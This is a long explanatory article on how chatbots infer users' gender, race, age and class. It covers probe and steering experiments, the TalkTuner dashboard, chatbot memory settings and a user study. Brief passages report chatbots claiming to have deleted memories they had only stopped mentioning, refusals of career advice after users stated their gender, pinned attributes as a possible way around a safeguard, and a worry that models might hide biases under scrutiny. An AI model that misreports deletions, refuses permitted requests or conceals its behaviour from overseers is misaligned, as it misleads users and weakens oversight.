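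The last row fits the idea of a single estimate least well. Telling the chatbot that the user is called Tyrone changed its answers in nearly the same way as giving it a typical White name, so most of the change came from the presence of a name and not from the race it suggested. The prompts gave both names and outright statements as notes in the chatbot's memory, and this shared format may account for much of the 0.84 between them.

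*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue in seven models and found that their results were highly correlated overall. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes from the answer without a cue, whereas Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. A model will tell nearly everyone with severe symptoms to see a doctor, whatever the cue, which raises the correlation between answers. Both groups found that the choice of cue can change which users seem to be at a disadvantage. Weeber and colleagues also found larger differences with highly explicit cues than with implicit ones, as one would expect if steering and outright statements both exaggerate what ordinary chats do.

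### Real mechanism or laboratory effect

The best evidence that ordinary chats use the directions researchers steer is still the removal test by Yan and colleagues. Removing exactly what a conversation added along those directions can't push the model further than the user did, although their largest effects came from stronger edits. A 2025 mediation analysis by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion for requests whose answers should vary with the user. Nobody has published a comparable removal test for medical, legal or salary advice in real conversations, where answers differ very little between groups without steering.

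The evidence that newer models suppress the effect comes mainly from the Aspen conversations and the tests with names. Two other findings weaken this idea. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, showed small gaps without steering, and in Zhong and colleagues' study of recognised AI researchers, the shifts in stated confidence and grading did not consistently shrink in newer versions of the 24 models.

On this evidence, steering is a reasonable guide to the direction in which an inference would push an answer, but a poor guide to how far it moves the answers real users get. An experiment on an open model could measure the gap. Researchers would run the Aspen and double-shift conversations, record how far each one moves the socioeconomic reading, and then steer a neutral conversation by the same amount. If the salary advice changed equally in both cases, steering would be a fair substitute for ordinary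 text. If it changed only under steering, something in the real conversations must be cancelling the effect, and researchers could look for it in the later layers.

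## Using the edit to undo a stereotyped inference

Steering can also undo a stereotyped inference. If a man asks a chatbot about clothing design and it begins to treat him as a woman, an edit towards "male" should correct this, provided someone knows he is a man. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this in *Reading Between the Prompts* on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Undoing a stereotyped inference first required separating what users say about themselves from the topics they bring up. The synthetic conversations that Chen and colleagues used mix the two, because a language model told to play a woman mostly conveys her gender through stereotypes.

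### Conversations built from templates

Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote the users' messages from templates. Each conversation starts with a greeting and continues for six rounds, in which the user asks for advice about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Some items are neutral, such as bread or watching movies, and others are stereotypes, such as miso soup for Asian users, beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. The researchers collected 404 stereotyped items, mostly from 141 social science articles. Some of these are real preferences of the group, so guessing a user's group from them may be reasonable on average but still wrong about a particular user.

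The study covers 13 groups: four by age, three by gender, four by race and two by socioeconomic status. The researchers found no stereotyped items for non-binary people, so non-binary users appear only through their greetings. The 14,000 conversations fall into four types.

| Greeting | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | Neutral | 250 |
| Reveals nothing | Stereotyped | 3,000 |
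| States the user's group | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States the user's group | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

The last type is the hardest test, because the user's own statement and the topics point to different groups.

The probes are trained only on the greetings, each followed by the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age and so on). They are therefore reading probes, but with an extra class, "no information", for greetings such as "Hello, how are you?" This class provides a direction for steering the chatbot towards treating the user as someone who has revealed nothing.

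The researchers also checked which group's name the model was most likely to write immediately after the unfinished sentence. Then they asked the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for example by asking what to wear to a black-tie wedding, and counted the answers that named exactly one group.

### Stereotypes against the user's own words

When users revealed nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics changed the probes' readings sharply. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, against 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Asking the models directly revealed almost nothing, because they rarely named a group.

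Stating a group helped, but did not always prevent a stereotyped inference. When women who had said they were women talked about stereotypically male topics, Llama's probe classified them as men 38.6% of the time by the end of the conversation, compared with 0.4% after neutral topics. Men who talked about stereotypically female topics were classified as women 28.6% of the time.

Results were worse for some groups in Gemma. White users with stereotypically Asian interests were identified as Asian 68% of the time and as White only 32%. Black users with stereotypically Hispanic interests were identified as Hispanic 74% of the time. Results for age and socioeconomic status were better in most cases.

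Gemma's probe is unreliable, though. After six rounds about things like bread and water, it classified as a child every user who had revealed nothing about themselves. A probe trained on greetings may stop working well later in a conversation.

The effect also appears in the models' answers, though it is smaller there. Llama named the wrong gender in 6.1% of its indirect answers to women who had talked about male-stereotyped topics. Gemma referred to non-binary users as women in 26.3% of answers after female-stereotyped topics, about twice the rate after neutral ones. With race, the more common problem was that Gemma stopped naming the race the user had stated. When asked directly about a user who had said she was Black, Gemma named her race in 71.6% of answers after neutral topics, but in only 18% after stereotypically Hispanic ones.

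### Steering back to the stated group

To correct the inference, Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's direction for the user's stated group to the activations at ten layers, as Chen and colleagues had done. They used a steering strength of 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights are about 100 times smaller than Llama's. They made this edit only while the model answered the test questions, so its earlier replies did not change.

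They report that after steering, the stated group was the model's most likely guess in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Their detailed results contain five exceptions among the 90 combinations of model, stated group and topics. The lowest rates are for non-binary users in Llama, at 53% and 55%. For Hispanic users in Gemma, the rate was about 69% after stereotypically Asian or Black topics, up from 4% and 14% without steering.

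This measure has two weaknesses. It tests the edit at the end of the same unfinished sentence used to train the probes, where the edit is most likely to work. It also allows ties. For older adults who talked about childish things, "older adult" and "child" tied as Gemma's most likely guess in every steered conversation, so the perfect score for that group is weak evidence that the edit worked.

The indirect questions are a better test because they resemble what people ask. The table shows how often the answers named only the user's stated group.

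| Model | Stated group | Topics stereotyped as | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics | Stereotyped topics, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Man | Female | 66.3% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Llama | White | Hispanic | 90.2% | 67.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama | Non-binary | Female | 68.9% | 69.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic | 57.3% | 46.2% | 85.3% |
| OLMo | Woman | Male | 34.4% | 26.2% | 91.7% |
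| OLMo | White | Hispanic | 12.5% | 11.5% | 91.0% |

A good repair would bring the last column back to the level of the neutral topics. In Llama, steering did that for men, partly did so for White users and made the result slightly worse for non-binary users. In Gemma and OLMo it overshot. OLMo seldom mentioned that a user was White even when nothing in the chat contradicted it, but after steering it did so in nine answers out of ten. Mentioning the user's group isn't always an improvement, either. Someone who asks which health risks are common in her racial group needs the model to consider her race, but someone who asks for a story may not want it mentioned.

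Neplenbroek and colleagues chose the steering strengths by looking at the quality of the text, and they show how one story changes as the strength N rises. A man who has been talking about stereotypically female hobbies, including clothing design, asks Gemma for a story about himself doing his favourite hobby. At 200, the strength they chose, the story is fluent and its hero, Michael, tends his garden. At 300 the hero is called only "he". At 500 the text contains odd phrases such as "working son" and some sentences break off. At the highest strength, the text keeps repeating itself about becoming a successful son.

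The word "son" probably comes from the probe's training data. The greetings described male users as "a man", "a guy", "a father" and "a son", among other things, so the direction for "male" may encode some of those words as well as the concept.

The fluent steered stories get the user's gender right, but even they replace the clothing design he had mentioned with woodwork, gardening, painting and model building. Although this is a single conversation, any repair of this kind risks the same error, because steering along a direction that represents men may also add typical male hobbies.

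### Steering towards no information

A user who has never mentioned her race has no stated group to steer towards, so the researchers steered towards "no information", hoping that the model would stop assuming anything. The table shows how often indirect answers named the stereotyped group before and after the edit.

| Model | Topics stereotyped as | Unsteered | Steered to "no information" |
|---|---|---|---|
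| Llama | Hispanic | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama | Asian | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| OLMo | Black | 32.5% | 43.8% |
| OLMo | Child | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemma | Female | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemma | Male | 34.6% | 27.5% |

In Llama and OLMo, the edit often strengthened the assumption it was meant to remove. In Gemma, mentions of gender fell modestly, by about a seventh for women and a fifth for men.

Measuring the model's most likely guess is little help here. The measure ranks the groups without an option for "unknown", so some group always comes first, even if the model is completely undecided. Measuring how evenly the model spreads its probability over the groups would be more informative.

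Judging by the rankings, "no information" may not be neutral. In OLMo, the edit raised "female" from 74% to 99% after female-stereotyped topics and lowered "male" from 95% to 52% after male-stereotyped ones. Likewise, "high income" rose and "low income" fell. The edit may have pushed OLMo towards assuming that the user is a well-off woman. But after male-stereotyped topics, OLMo mentioned men more often in its answers to indirect questions when the edit was applied, so the two measures conflict.

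Models may have no neutral default user to return to when an edit removes a stereotyped inference. In conversations on neutral topics that revealed nothing about the user, Llama's most likely guesses were "female" and "low income" every time and "White" 99.6% of the time. Holmov and colleagues found a different default, a middle-income European man, in the real conversations they studied, which suggests that the default depends on how researchers look for it.

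### Why asserting may be easier than removing

Neplenbroek and colleagues don't explain why one edit worked and the other mostly failed, so the explanations here are conjecture.

One possibility is geometric. Suppose a single number tracks how strongly the model represents a user as female. A user who has revealed nothing is at 1, a man who likes clothing design is at 4, and another man with less stereotypically feminine interests is at 2. If the model treats anyone below −1 as male, subtracting 8 puts both men well within that range. Making them neutral means bringing each to 1, by subtracting 3 from the first and 1 from the second. The same large edit can therefore assert an identity for both users, but a neutral result requires adjusting the size of the edit for each one.

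The "no information" class offered a way around this because it has its own direction. But its probe learned only to tell greetings with a self-description from greetings without one. Its direction may therefore mean "this user has not introduced herself", which was already true of these users and is compatible with assuming that a user is Asian because she likes miso soup. Holmov and colleagues found poor transfer from explicit cues to natural conversations, which also suggests that introductions and hints leave different traces.

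The cues also stay in the conversation. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied something similar in task dialogues, where a user might ask for a table at six and then change it to eight. They tested eight models on 214 matched pairs of dialogues. In each pair, the same value still applied in one dialogue and had been replaced in the other. Stopping the model from drawing on the words where the user first gave the value lowered its preference for that value by 14.7 in log-odds when it still applied and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. The outdated value therefore still had some influence, though less than half as much. A hobby mentioned in the second round could likewise go on affecting answers after an edit to the user model.

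Or the topics may affect the response directly, without going through the user model, as Neplenbroek and colleagues later concluded from real conversations. A story about a festival, written after six rounds about Korean food, might feature Korean food whatever the model has inferred about the user's race. This would explain why steering to "no information" didn't help, but not why mentions of the stereotyped group rose. Steering equally hard in random directions would show whether the rise was specific to the "no information" direction or a side effect of disturbing the model.

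Deleting the stereotype's direction avoids the need for a neutral one. Yan and colleagues tested this on film recommendations and compared it with asking the model to ignore demographics. In Qwen3 8B, deletion at five times the strength needed to remove the direction exactly moved the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as far from the cued answer as the request did. In Mistral 7B, the request sometimes moved them closer to the stereotype. The measure counts any change in the films' plots, so part of deletion's advantage may come from changes unrelated to the stereotype.

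Deletion sets every user to 0 along the direction, but the neutral user in the example above is not at 0. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a paper on bias in hiring, describes a more general method called affine editing. It sets every user to a chosen value, such as 1, wherever they started. The difficulty is deciding which value is neutral. The average user's value won't work if the average user is a European man.

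Removing an inference can also remove useful personalization. Yan and colleagues point out that a child may benefit from film suggestions suited to her age, and an edit that deletes the inferred age would remove those suggestions along with the stereotypes.

### When the user changes during the chat

Editing out a wrong inference matters less if the model corrects it as the conversation goes on. A small experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested how quickly that happens, using age probes trained on Chen and colleagues' conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote chats in which the first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In some chats the change was announced, as when a boy says he has to go to bed and his mother takes over the computer. In others it was abrupt, as when a question about a teddy bear is followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines.

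The probe's reading switched almost at once when the change of user was announced. Without an announcement, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group, and was fastest for adolescents. In one unannounced change from a child to an adult, the probe still classified the user as an adolescent two messages later.

These results probably overstate how well the model updates its estimate of the user's age when the user changes. The experiment had only four conversations for each pair of age groups, and it counted a revision as complete the first time the probe gave the right answer, even if later readings wavered. The probe may also have followed the topic of the latest message, since a memo about deadlines sounds adult whether or not the model has inferred that the user has changed.

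The researcher also asked the model directly for the user's age group. The model mostly answered "child", regardless of the probe's reading. Steering towards the true age group made its answers more accurate.

Quick revision can also cause mistakes. To recognise the mother from her memo, a model has to let later cues outweigh earlier ones, but the same habit lets talk of clothing design outweigh a man's statement that he is a man. The model can't always tell from the text alone whether the user is new or has just changed the subject. An explicit statement ought to count for more than a topic, and in the clash conversations it often does, but not reliably.

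A correction typed into the chat may also fade. Dokme and Heck found that right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new value than on the old one. Four turns later, that difference had disappeared in four models and reversed in the other four. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that when a model's representations drifted during a conversation about chakras, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly reversed the drift. Neither study measured inferences about who the user is, so it is still unclear how long a typed correction to the user model lasts. An edit to the activations doesn't depend on the model remembering the correction, because the system can reapply it for every answer.

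## A dashboard that shows the inferences and lets users correct them

TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues' prototype, lets users make that kind of edit themselves. A panel beside the chat lists the four user attributes, each marked "unknown" until the user sends a message. After each turn, the panel shows the most likely value for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. Clicking an attribute opens the full list of its values. Users can pin a value with the arrow next to it, then have the chatbot answer the last question again.

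Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described his own session in *The Atlantic* in May 2025, and Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* reproduces part of his account. He asked what to give at a baby shower. The panel listed him as a young, middle-class woman, and the chatbot suggested diapers, wipes or a gift certificate. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the panel changed his class to upper, and the chatbot suggested Gucci Baby and Cartier. He then explained that the baby was his boss's and that he would be taking the subway from the factory in Queens where he worked. The panel changed to working-class and male, and the chatbot suggested a baby blanket or a thank-you card. His last message didn't state his gender, so the mention of a factory job probably caused that change.

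### How the panel works

Each part of the interface corresponds to one of the probes or edits that Chen and colleagues had tested.

| What the user sees | What produces it |
|---|---|
| A percentage after each turn | The reading probes, applied to the conversation so far |
| The list of values for an attribute | One probe for each value, trained to tell it from the others |
| An arrow that pins a value | The control probe's direction for that value, added at ten layers while the chatbot writes |
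| A regenerated answer | The chatbot running again on the same chat text, with the edit switched on |

The percentages are easy to misread as the chance that the guess about the user is right. The probes that produce them were trained on role-played users who made the attribute clear. A real person asking about train times gives far fewer clues, so a guess shown at 90% could be wrong much more often than one time in ten.

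The label "Unknown" can also mislead. It means there is nothing to read yet, but a user could think the chatbot starts without assumptions, although models can have strong defaults. Weaver reports that in TalkTuner even "Hi, how are you?" can move the age reading from child to adolescent or adult. A user who sees a reading appear after a greeting might wonder what she revealed about herself, even if she revealed nothing.

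A regenerated answer would differ a little even without a pin, so to see the pin's effect, a user would have to regenerate the answer a few times with it and a few times without it.

It is unclear what percentage the panel should show once a value is pinned. It could show 100%, since the user chose the value. It could instead take a new reading with the edit on, but the edit pushes the activations along a direction that the control probe learned for the same value, so the reading would probably be high whatever the chatbot did next. Either number would mostly show that the setting is on. Choi and colleagues' decoder had the same weakness, since its answer changed well before the chat model's behaviour did.

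A fresh reading taken without the edit would be more useful. It would show what the chatbot would infer from the conversation if the user removed the pin, so she could see whether her later messages had corrected the mistake. Showing this reading next to the pinned value would help her tell the two apart.

### An imprecise instrument

Chen and colleagues wanted the design to show users how the chatbot represents them, give them controls for correcting that representation, and improve the chat without distracting from it. These goals conflict, since every extra number makes the panel more open but also more distracting. As a compromise, the panel hides the full list of values until a user asks for it.

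The dashboard's designers knew their probes were imperfect and compared the panel with early fuel gauges, which were also imprecise but still useful to drivers. The comparison is a reasonable argument for trying the idea, since a gauge that is roughly right about an empty tank is much better than none.

A TalkTuner user can check whether the dashboard describes her correctly, but not whether it shows what the chatbot has inferred. If the panel shows a woman in her thirties and she is one, she will probably trust it, although the chatbot may be acting on something else. If the reading is wrong, the chatbot may have misjudged her or the probe may have misread the chatbot, and she can't easily tell which. Regenerating the answer with a correction gives her some evidence, because a large change suggests that the attribute matters to that question.

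### Why not just type it in?

A user who doesn't like the chatbot's guess can already type "I'm a man" or "I'm on a tight budget". Chen and colleagues argue that the dashboard's controls work better, keep personal facts out of the conversation, and don't wear off as the conversation gets longer.

The evidence on effectiveness is mixed. In their 2025 follow-up, editing an attribute had the same effect on the answers as stating it, which is a reason to trust editing but not to prefer it over stating the attribute. The controls have a clearer advantage when the topics of the chat contradict what the user has said about herself. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that steering mostly restored the stated group in such chats, though it overshot in Gemma and OLMo.

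Typing an attribute into the chat can also trigger a refusal, as it did when users told GPT-5 their gender before asking for career advice. A pinned attribute might avoid that kind of refusal because the chat wouldn't mention gender. This would help a man who wants suit recommendations, but a developer who trained the chatbot not to base career advice on gender would see it as a way around a safeguard.

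Typing is much more flexible than pinning. TalkTuner has only twelve values, so a user can't pin "non-binary", "vegetarian" or "retired but still paying a mortgage". She also can't attach conditions. She can type "I earn a lot but I want a cheap car", but pinning "upper" would push the chatbot towards expensive cars, and pinning "lower" might make it leave out the brands.

The privacy argument is right about the conversation itself. A typed fact stays in the chat log, and a chatbot with a memory feature may copy it into its notes, while a pin adds nothing to the log. But the edit happens inside the model, which for most chatbots runs on the company's computers, so the company has to receive the setting to apply it. The company could then store it, and "socioeconomic status: lower, set by the user" would be a tidier piece of personal data than anything in the chat, and worth more to an advertiser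 than a guess because the user has confirmed it. Anyone reading a log in which the chatbot recommends discount shops can also work out roughly how it had been set.

The evidence suggests that the controls are less prone to drift than typed corrections. The corrections that Dokme and Heck studied lost their advantage within four turns, while the system reapplies a pin to every word of every answer.

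The same persistence can be a drawback. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the small experiment on Llama 3.2 3B that simulated a change of user during a chat, found that steering away from the user's real age group made the model worse at acting on that age group. If a boy pins "child" and his mother then takes over the chat, she will get answers for a child until she notices the setting. Even after she removes the pin, the earlier answers remain part of the model's input, so a few replies written for a child might keep its estimate of her age low for a while.

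### What commercial chatbots offer

As of late 2026, the big commercial chatbots all let users see and change some of the information held about them, but the chatbots show only stored text. The table compares their settings with TalkTuner, using OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and a Google help page.

| | What the user can see | What the user can change |
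|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Estimates of four attributes, read from activations | Pin a value and regenerate the answer |
| ChatGPT | A summary or a list of remembered details, and some of the sources behind an answer | Correct, delete, or ask it not to mention something |
| Claude | A list of topics, each with a short text | Edit or delete any topic, and choose whether to store sensitive ones |
| Gemini | Past chats and the Google apps connected to it | Delete chats, disconnect apps, or redo an answer without personalization |

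Gemini's "Try without personalization" is the nearest thing to TalkTuner's regenerate button. It lets the user compare an answer that uses her data with one that doesn't. In March 2026, however, Google offered it only to paying adult users in the United States. It also leaves out her past chats, instructions and connected apps all at once, so she can't tell which of them changed the answer. The current conversation stays in place, along with any cues it contains.

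ChatGPT's list of sources comes closer to an explanation, since it can show the email or old chat that shaped an answer, and users can mark a source as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. An inference the model makes internally from several innocent details would be missing, because no single document contains it.

In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's career test, a remembered sport shifted GPT-5's advice. A user who checked her memory settings would find a true and harmless note about her sport. She could delete it, but nothing on the screen would suggest that it was affecting her career advice. Claude's default settings have the same gap. Anthropic doesn't store topics such as gender identity, race, health or politics unless the user opts in, but a sport isn't on that list.

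### Who writes the notes

Users ask for very few of the notes a chatbot keeps about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who had obtained it under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The data included 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users, and ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked.

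The researchers counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". That would miss requests phrased another way, such as "from now on, call me Sam". It may also miss requests in other languages, since the examples they list are all English and more than half the users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share of requested memories may therefore be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for most memories to have been requested.

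GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as restating or paraphrasing the user's own words, 14% as following logically from them, and 9% as having little or no support. Some of those last notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

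A memory page shows mainly what the user has told the chatbot, while TalkTuner shows what the chatbot has inferred from it. Even if all of a user's saved notes are accurate, she could still be getting advice meant for someone poorer. But the notes cover much more than TalkTuner's four demographic attributes. About half of them contained something psychological, most often a goal or a wish, and one recorded a fear of failure about career decisions.

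It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT followed OpenAI's own rule against saving sensitive facts unprompted. The *Columbia Journalism Review* overview *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that 28% of notes contained sensitive data, but that figure counts any personal data, which under the GDPR includes a name. The share with special-category data, such as health or religion, was 7%. GPT-4o did this sorting as well, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time, so both percentages are approximate. Even so, 35% of the users had something about their health in memory.

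These figures cover only the explicit list of saved memories. ChatGPT now also builds a profile from old conversations through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). Users can correct the resulting summary, but it is high-level and leaves things out.

A ChatGPT user who wants to remove a fact has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any copy in her files or connected apps. Bogen reports in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that in tests by her team at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, some systems said they had removed a memory and only when questioned said that they were just not mentioning it. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT couldn't, and asked for the transcript. The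 tests, from 2025, are also old by now, but deletion is still difficult because a fact that has shaped many conversations leaves traces in all of them.

Dash and colleagues propose dealing with the problem before the user sends a message. Their tool warns the user what a chatbot might record and offers a rewording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided tying the sensitive fact to the user. Rewording should keep the fact out of a saved note, but it may do less to prevent an inference inside the model, which could still treat someone who asks about quitting cannabis as a likely user of it. Dash and colleagues didn't test that.

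None of the settings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe shows an estimate read from the model's activations. To see one, a person has to use a research tool on a model with public weights, as Zittrain did with Llama.

### Asking companies to disclose the estimates

Zittrain's article was largely about what the public should do with this ability. As Weaver quotes him, people could "ask or demand" that companies share basic information about what their models "believe" about users, and let users correct wrong impressions. The Berkman Klein Center quotes a passage in which he puts a condition on such corrections, saying that users can try to insist that a model "believe" something different to the extent that its stereotyping can be measured accurately.

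He also wanted "users or their proxies" to be able to see how a model's behaviour changes with its stereotypes, according to Slashdot. Proxies matter because a single user sees only her own answers. She might learn from a dashboard that the chatbot has inferred she is working-class, but not that it gives richer people a longer list of clinics. An auditor could set each inferred value in turn, ask the same question and compare the answers, without any user having to look at the dashboard.

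Two readers of the Slashdot post raised common objections. One said that a human adviser would make the same deductions. Another said that words like "beliefs" and "judgments" are misleading because the model is only matching statistical patterns. The second is a fair complaint about language, but it doesn't affect the proposal, since the gift suggestions changed whatever we call the cause. The first is stronger, because people accept that a shop assistant will size them up. But they can also go to a different shop, where the assistant might be less sure that factory workers are men. Chatbot users have fewer alternatives, since millions of them talk to the same few models.

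At a 2025 Berkman Klein Center workshop on these questions, participants proposed that companies give users access to the traits inferred about them, that researchers test probes on real conversations, and that governments create incentives for companies to open their models. Weaver reports that participants also worried that some probes may reflect stereotypes more than insight, that interfaces may oversimplify, that models might start hiding their biases under scrutiny, and that malicious people could use the dashboards.

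A disclosure rule would also have to specify what counts as the inferred trait. A company could comply by having the chatbot answer "What gender do you think I am?", which is a poor guide to what its activations hold. Careful methods can also disagree, as those of Neplenbroek and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues did about the default user. A rule could avoid some of these problems by requiring a company to show that changing the disclosed estimate changes the chatbot's answers, since the company could otherwise publish whichever readout looked best.

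Companies may have little reason to offer such a dashboard voluntarily. A car dealer whose sales chatbot has estimated a buyer's budget wouldn't want her to see the figure, let alone lower it before asking for a price. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of companies whose general chatbots carry ads. CJR reports that OpenAI's trial of ads passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

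Showing users these estimates creates a privacy risk. An estimate in the activations exists only while the model is computing an answer, unless the company records it. Someone who requests a copy of her data, as the users in the memory study did, receives her chats and saved notes but not unrecorded estimates. To show a user on a dashboard that the chatbot has classified her as lower-class, the company has to run the probe and send her the result, and it then has an explicit record of her inferred class unless it deletes it. A rule that requires companies to show these estimates would therefore need to specify how long they may keep them and what else they may use them for.

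## What people said when they used the dashboard

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people through advertisements to try TalkTuner and paid each $30. Eleven were women and eight were men. Sixteen were students or researchers, most came from science or technology, and all had used a chatbot before. Nine had doctorates, one had a master's degree and nine had college degrees.

Each participant asked the chatbot for help choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a dream vacation and designing an exercise plan. They were asked to mention at least two considerations for each task, such as the party's theme or their daily schedule. The suggested considerations didn't include age, gender, class or education, so the dashboard relied mostly on indirect clues.

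Participants used a different interface for each task:

- a plain chat window
- the chat with a dashboard that they could read but not change
- the chat with a dashboard whose values they could pin before asking for a new answer

Participants thought aloud as they worked. They filled in one questionnaire after the plain chat and another after the version with controls, and the session ended with an interview.

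Chen and colleagues randomized the tasks, so no interface was always paired with the party or the vacation. They don't report varying the order of the interfaces, and their description suggests that everyone started with the plain chat and finished with the controls. That order is sensible for teaching people a new tool, but it weakens the comparison. By the time participants rated the full dashboard, they had practiced with the chatbot for two tasks and could probably tell which version the researchers hoped they would like. Participants also didn't fill out a questionnaire after using the read-only dashboard, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the effect came from seeing the user model and how much from being able to change it.

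Three of the researchers sorted the interview comments into 28 themes. The table shows how many of the 19 participants made the main points.

| What participants said | Number |
|---|---|
| The dashboard was enjoyable, and they would like to use it in future | 11 |
| Their trust depended on whether the user model was accurate | 10 |
| Seeing the user model was engaging or interesting | 9 |
| They were surprised that a user model existed and was accurate | 8 |
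| The dashboard made the chatbot more transparent | 7 |
| They were worried about privacy | 7 |
| The chatbot's guesses resembled the way people size each other up | 6 |
| Seeing the user model could be uncomfortable, especially when it was wrong | 6 |
| Seeing the chatbot's guesses about them was uncomfortable | 5 |
| Using the controls was simpler than typing a long prompt | 5 |

These numbers aren't all comparable. The interviewer asked everyone about privacy, so 12 people had a chance to voice a concern and didn't. The interviewer didn't ask anyone to compare the controls with typing, so others besides the five who did may also have preferred the controls.

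### How often the dashboard was right

Chen and colleagues compared the readings with what participants had reported about their age, gender and education. They hadn't asked about income or class, so they couldn't check the fourth attribute. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time on average.

Guessing at random among the available values would score about 36%. However, every participant had at least a college degree, and 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34, which the dashboard counts as adult. If the other two were under 65, a dashboard that ignored the conversation and always displayed "adult, college, female" would have scored 86%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because it relies on knowing who signed up. But two of the three attributes had the same right answer for nearly everyone, so the study couldn't test whether the dashboard recognizes a teenager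 or someone who left school early.

Three participants also noticed that the user model kept changing and lost track of information they had given at the start.

The readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the dashboard had little information. Accuracy rose steadily during the conversation for men but improved little for women. Chen and colleagues looked at the chats of the six women who had taken more than four turns and found that the dashboard had misread three of them.

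| Task | What she told the chatbot | What the dashboard displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation | She wanted ideas for camping | Male, some schooling |
| Party outfit | She didn't own any dresses | Male, some schooling |
| Vacation | She enjoyed outdoor activities | Male |

Both women placed in "some schooling", the lowest level, had college degrees or higher.

Chen and colleagues describe this as bias in the reading probe, and they warn that the gap between men and women may not be statistically significant in such a small group. The bias could come from stereotypes in the synthetic conversations used to train the probe, if the male users in them often go camping. Llama 2 Chat itself may also associate camping with men.

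When one of the misread women told the chatbot that she was a girl, it left hiking out of its recommendations, and she asked why. This suggests that stereotypes may affect the chatbot's answers as well as the readings. Her complaint is stronger evidence about the chatbot itself if she typed that she was a girl than if she pinned "female", because the control probe may have learned the same stereotypes as the reading probe.

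### The biases that participants found

Nearly half of the participants used the dashboard to identify biased answers. The biases ranged from slight changes in tone to missing information. One participant found that the answer became much shorter after a change to the user's inferred education or socioeconomic status.

The most troubling complaints were about gender. Three participants got longer, more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, found that the chatbot's answers improved when she pinned "male". She said it felt as though "there was an extra filter" that might be keeping information from her, and it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

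Each participant saw only one or a few answers at each setting, so some of these differences could be chance. Chance is less likely because several people noticed the same pattern, but they may have been looking for it, since a gender control prompts people to check whether men get better answers. Pinning may also exaggerate the gap between the answers men and women get in ordinary chats.

One man asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot planned an eight-day trip. For a user on a tight budget, it could suggest cheaper hotels or point out that a shorter stay would cost less, but it shouldn't change the length he asked for without saying so. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias, and a test that only asked GPT-4 which of two answers suited a poorer user would have missed it.

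The same man had been getting suggestions for dresses. He would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for a man, since he wanted men's clothes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good design for users like him may let them understand and control bias rather than remove all of it automatically. They acknowledge that giving each person the biases they want may not be good for society as a whole, and leave that question open.

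The correct setting gave him a more useful answer, but it gave the woman who preferred the "male" answers a worse one, so she had to choose between describing herself accurately and getting good advice. The dashboard can't solve her problem, because no setting makes the chatbot give women the same detail as men.

But the controls let her discover the problem. Without them, she would have seen only the answer for a woman and had nothing to compare it with. She said she got caught up in wondering what other people's answers would look like.

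### What happened to trust

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was accurate. One said that a correct user model "made me trust the chatbot more" because the chatbot seemed to understand what they were looking for. The controls could also raise trust, because people could use them to fix mistakes. Finding a stereotyped answer often lowered trust. Some participants' trust didn't change, either because the four attributes had nothing to do with their task or because they weren't sure that user models exist.

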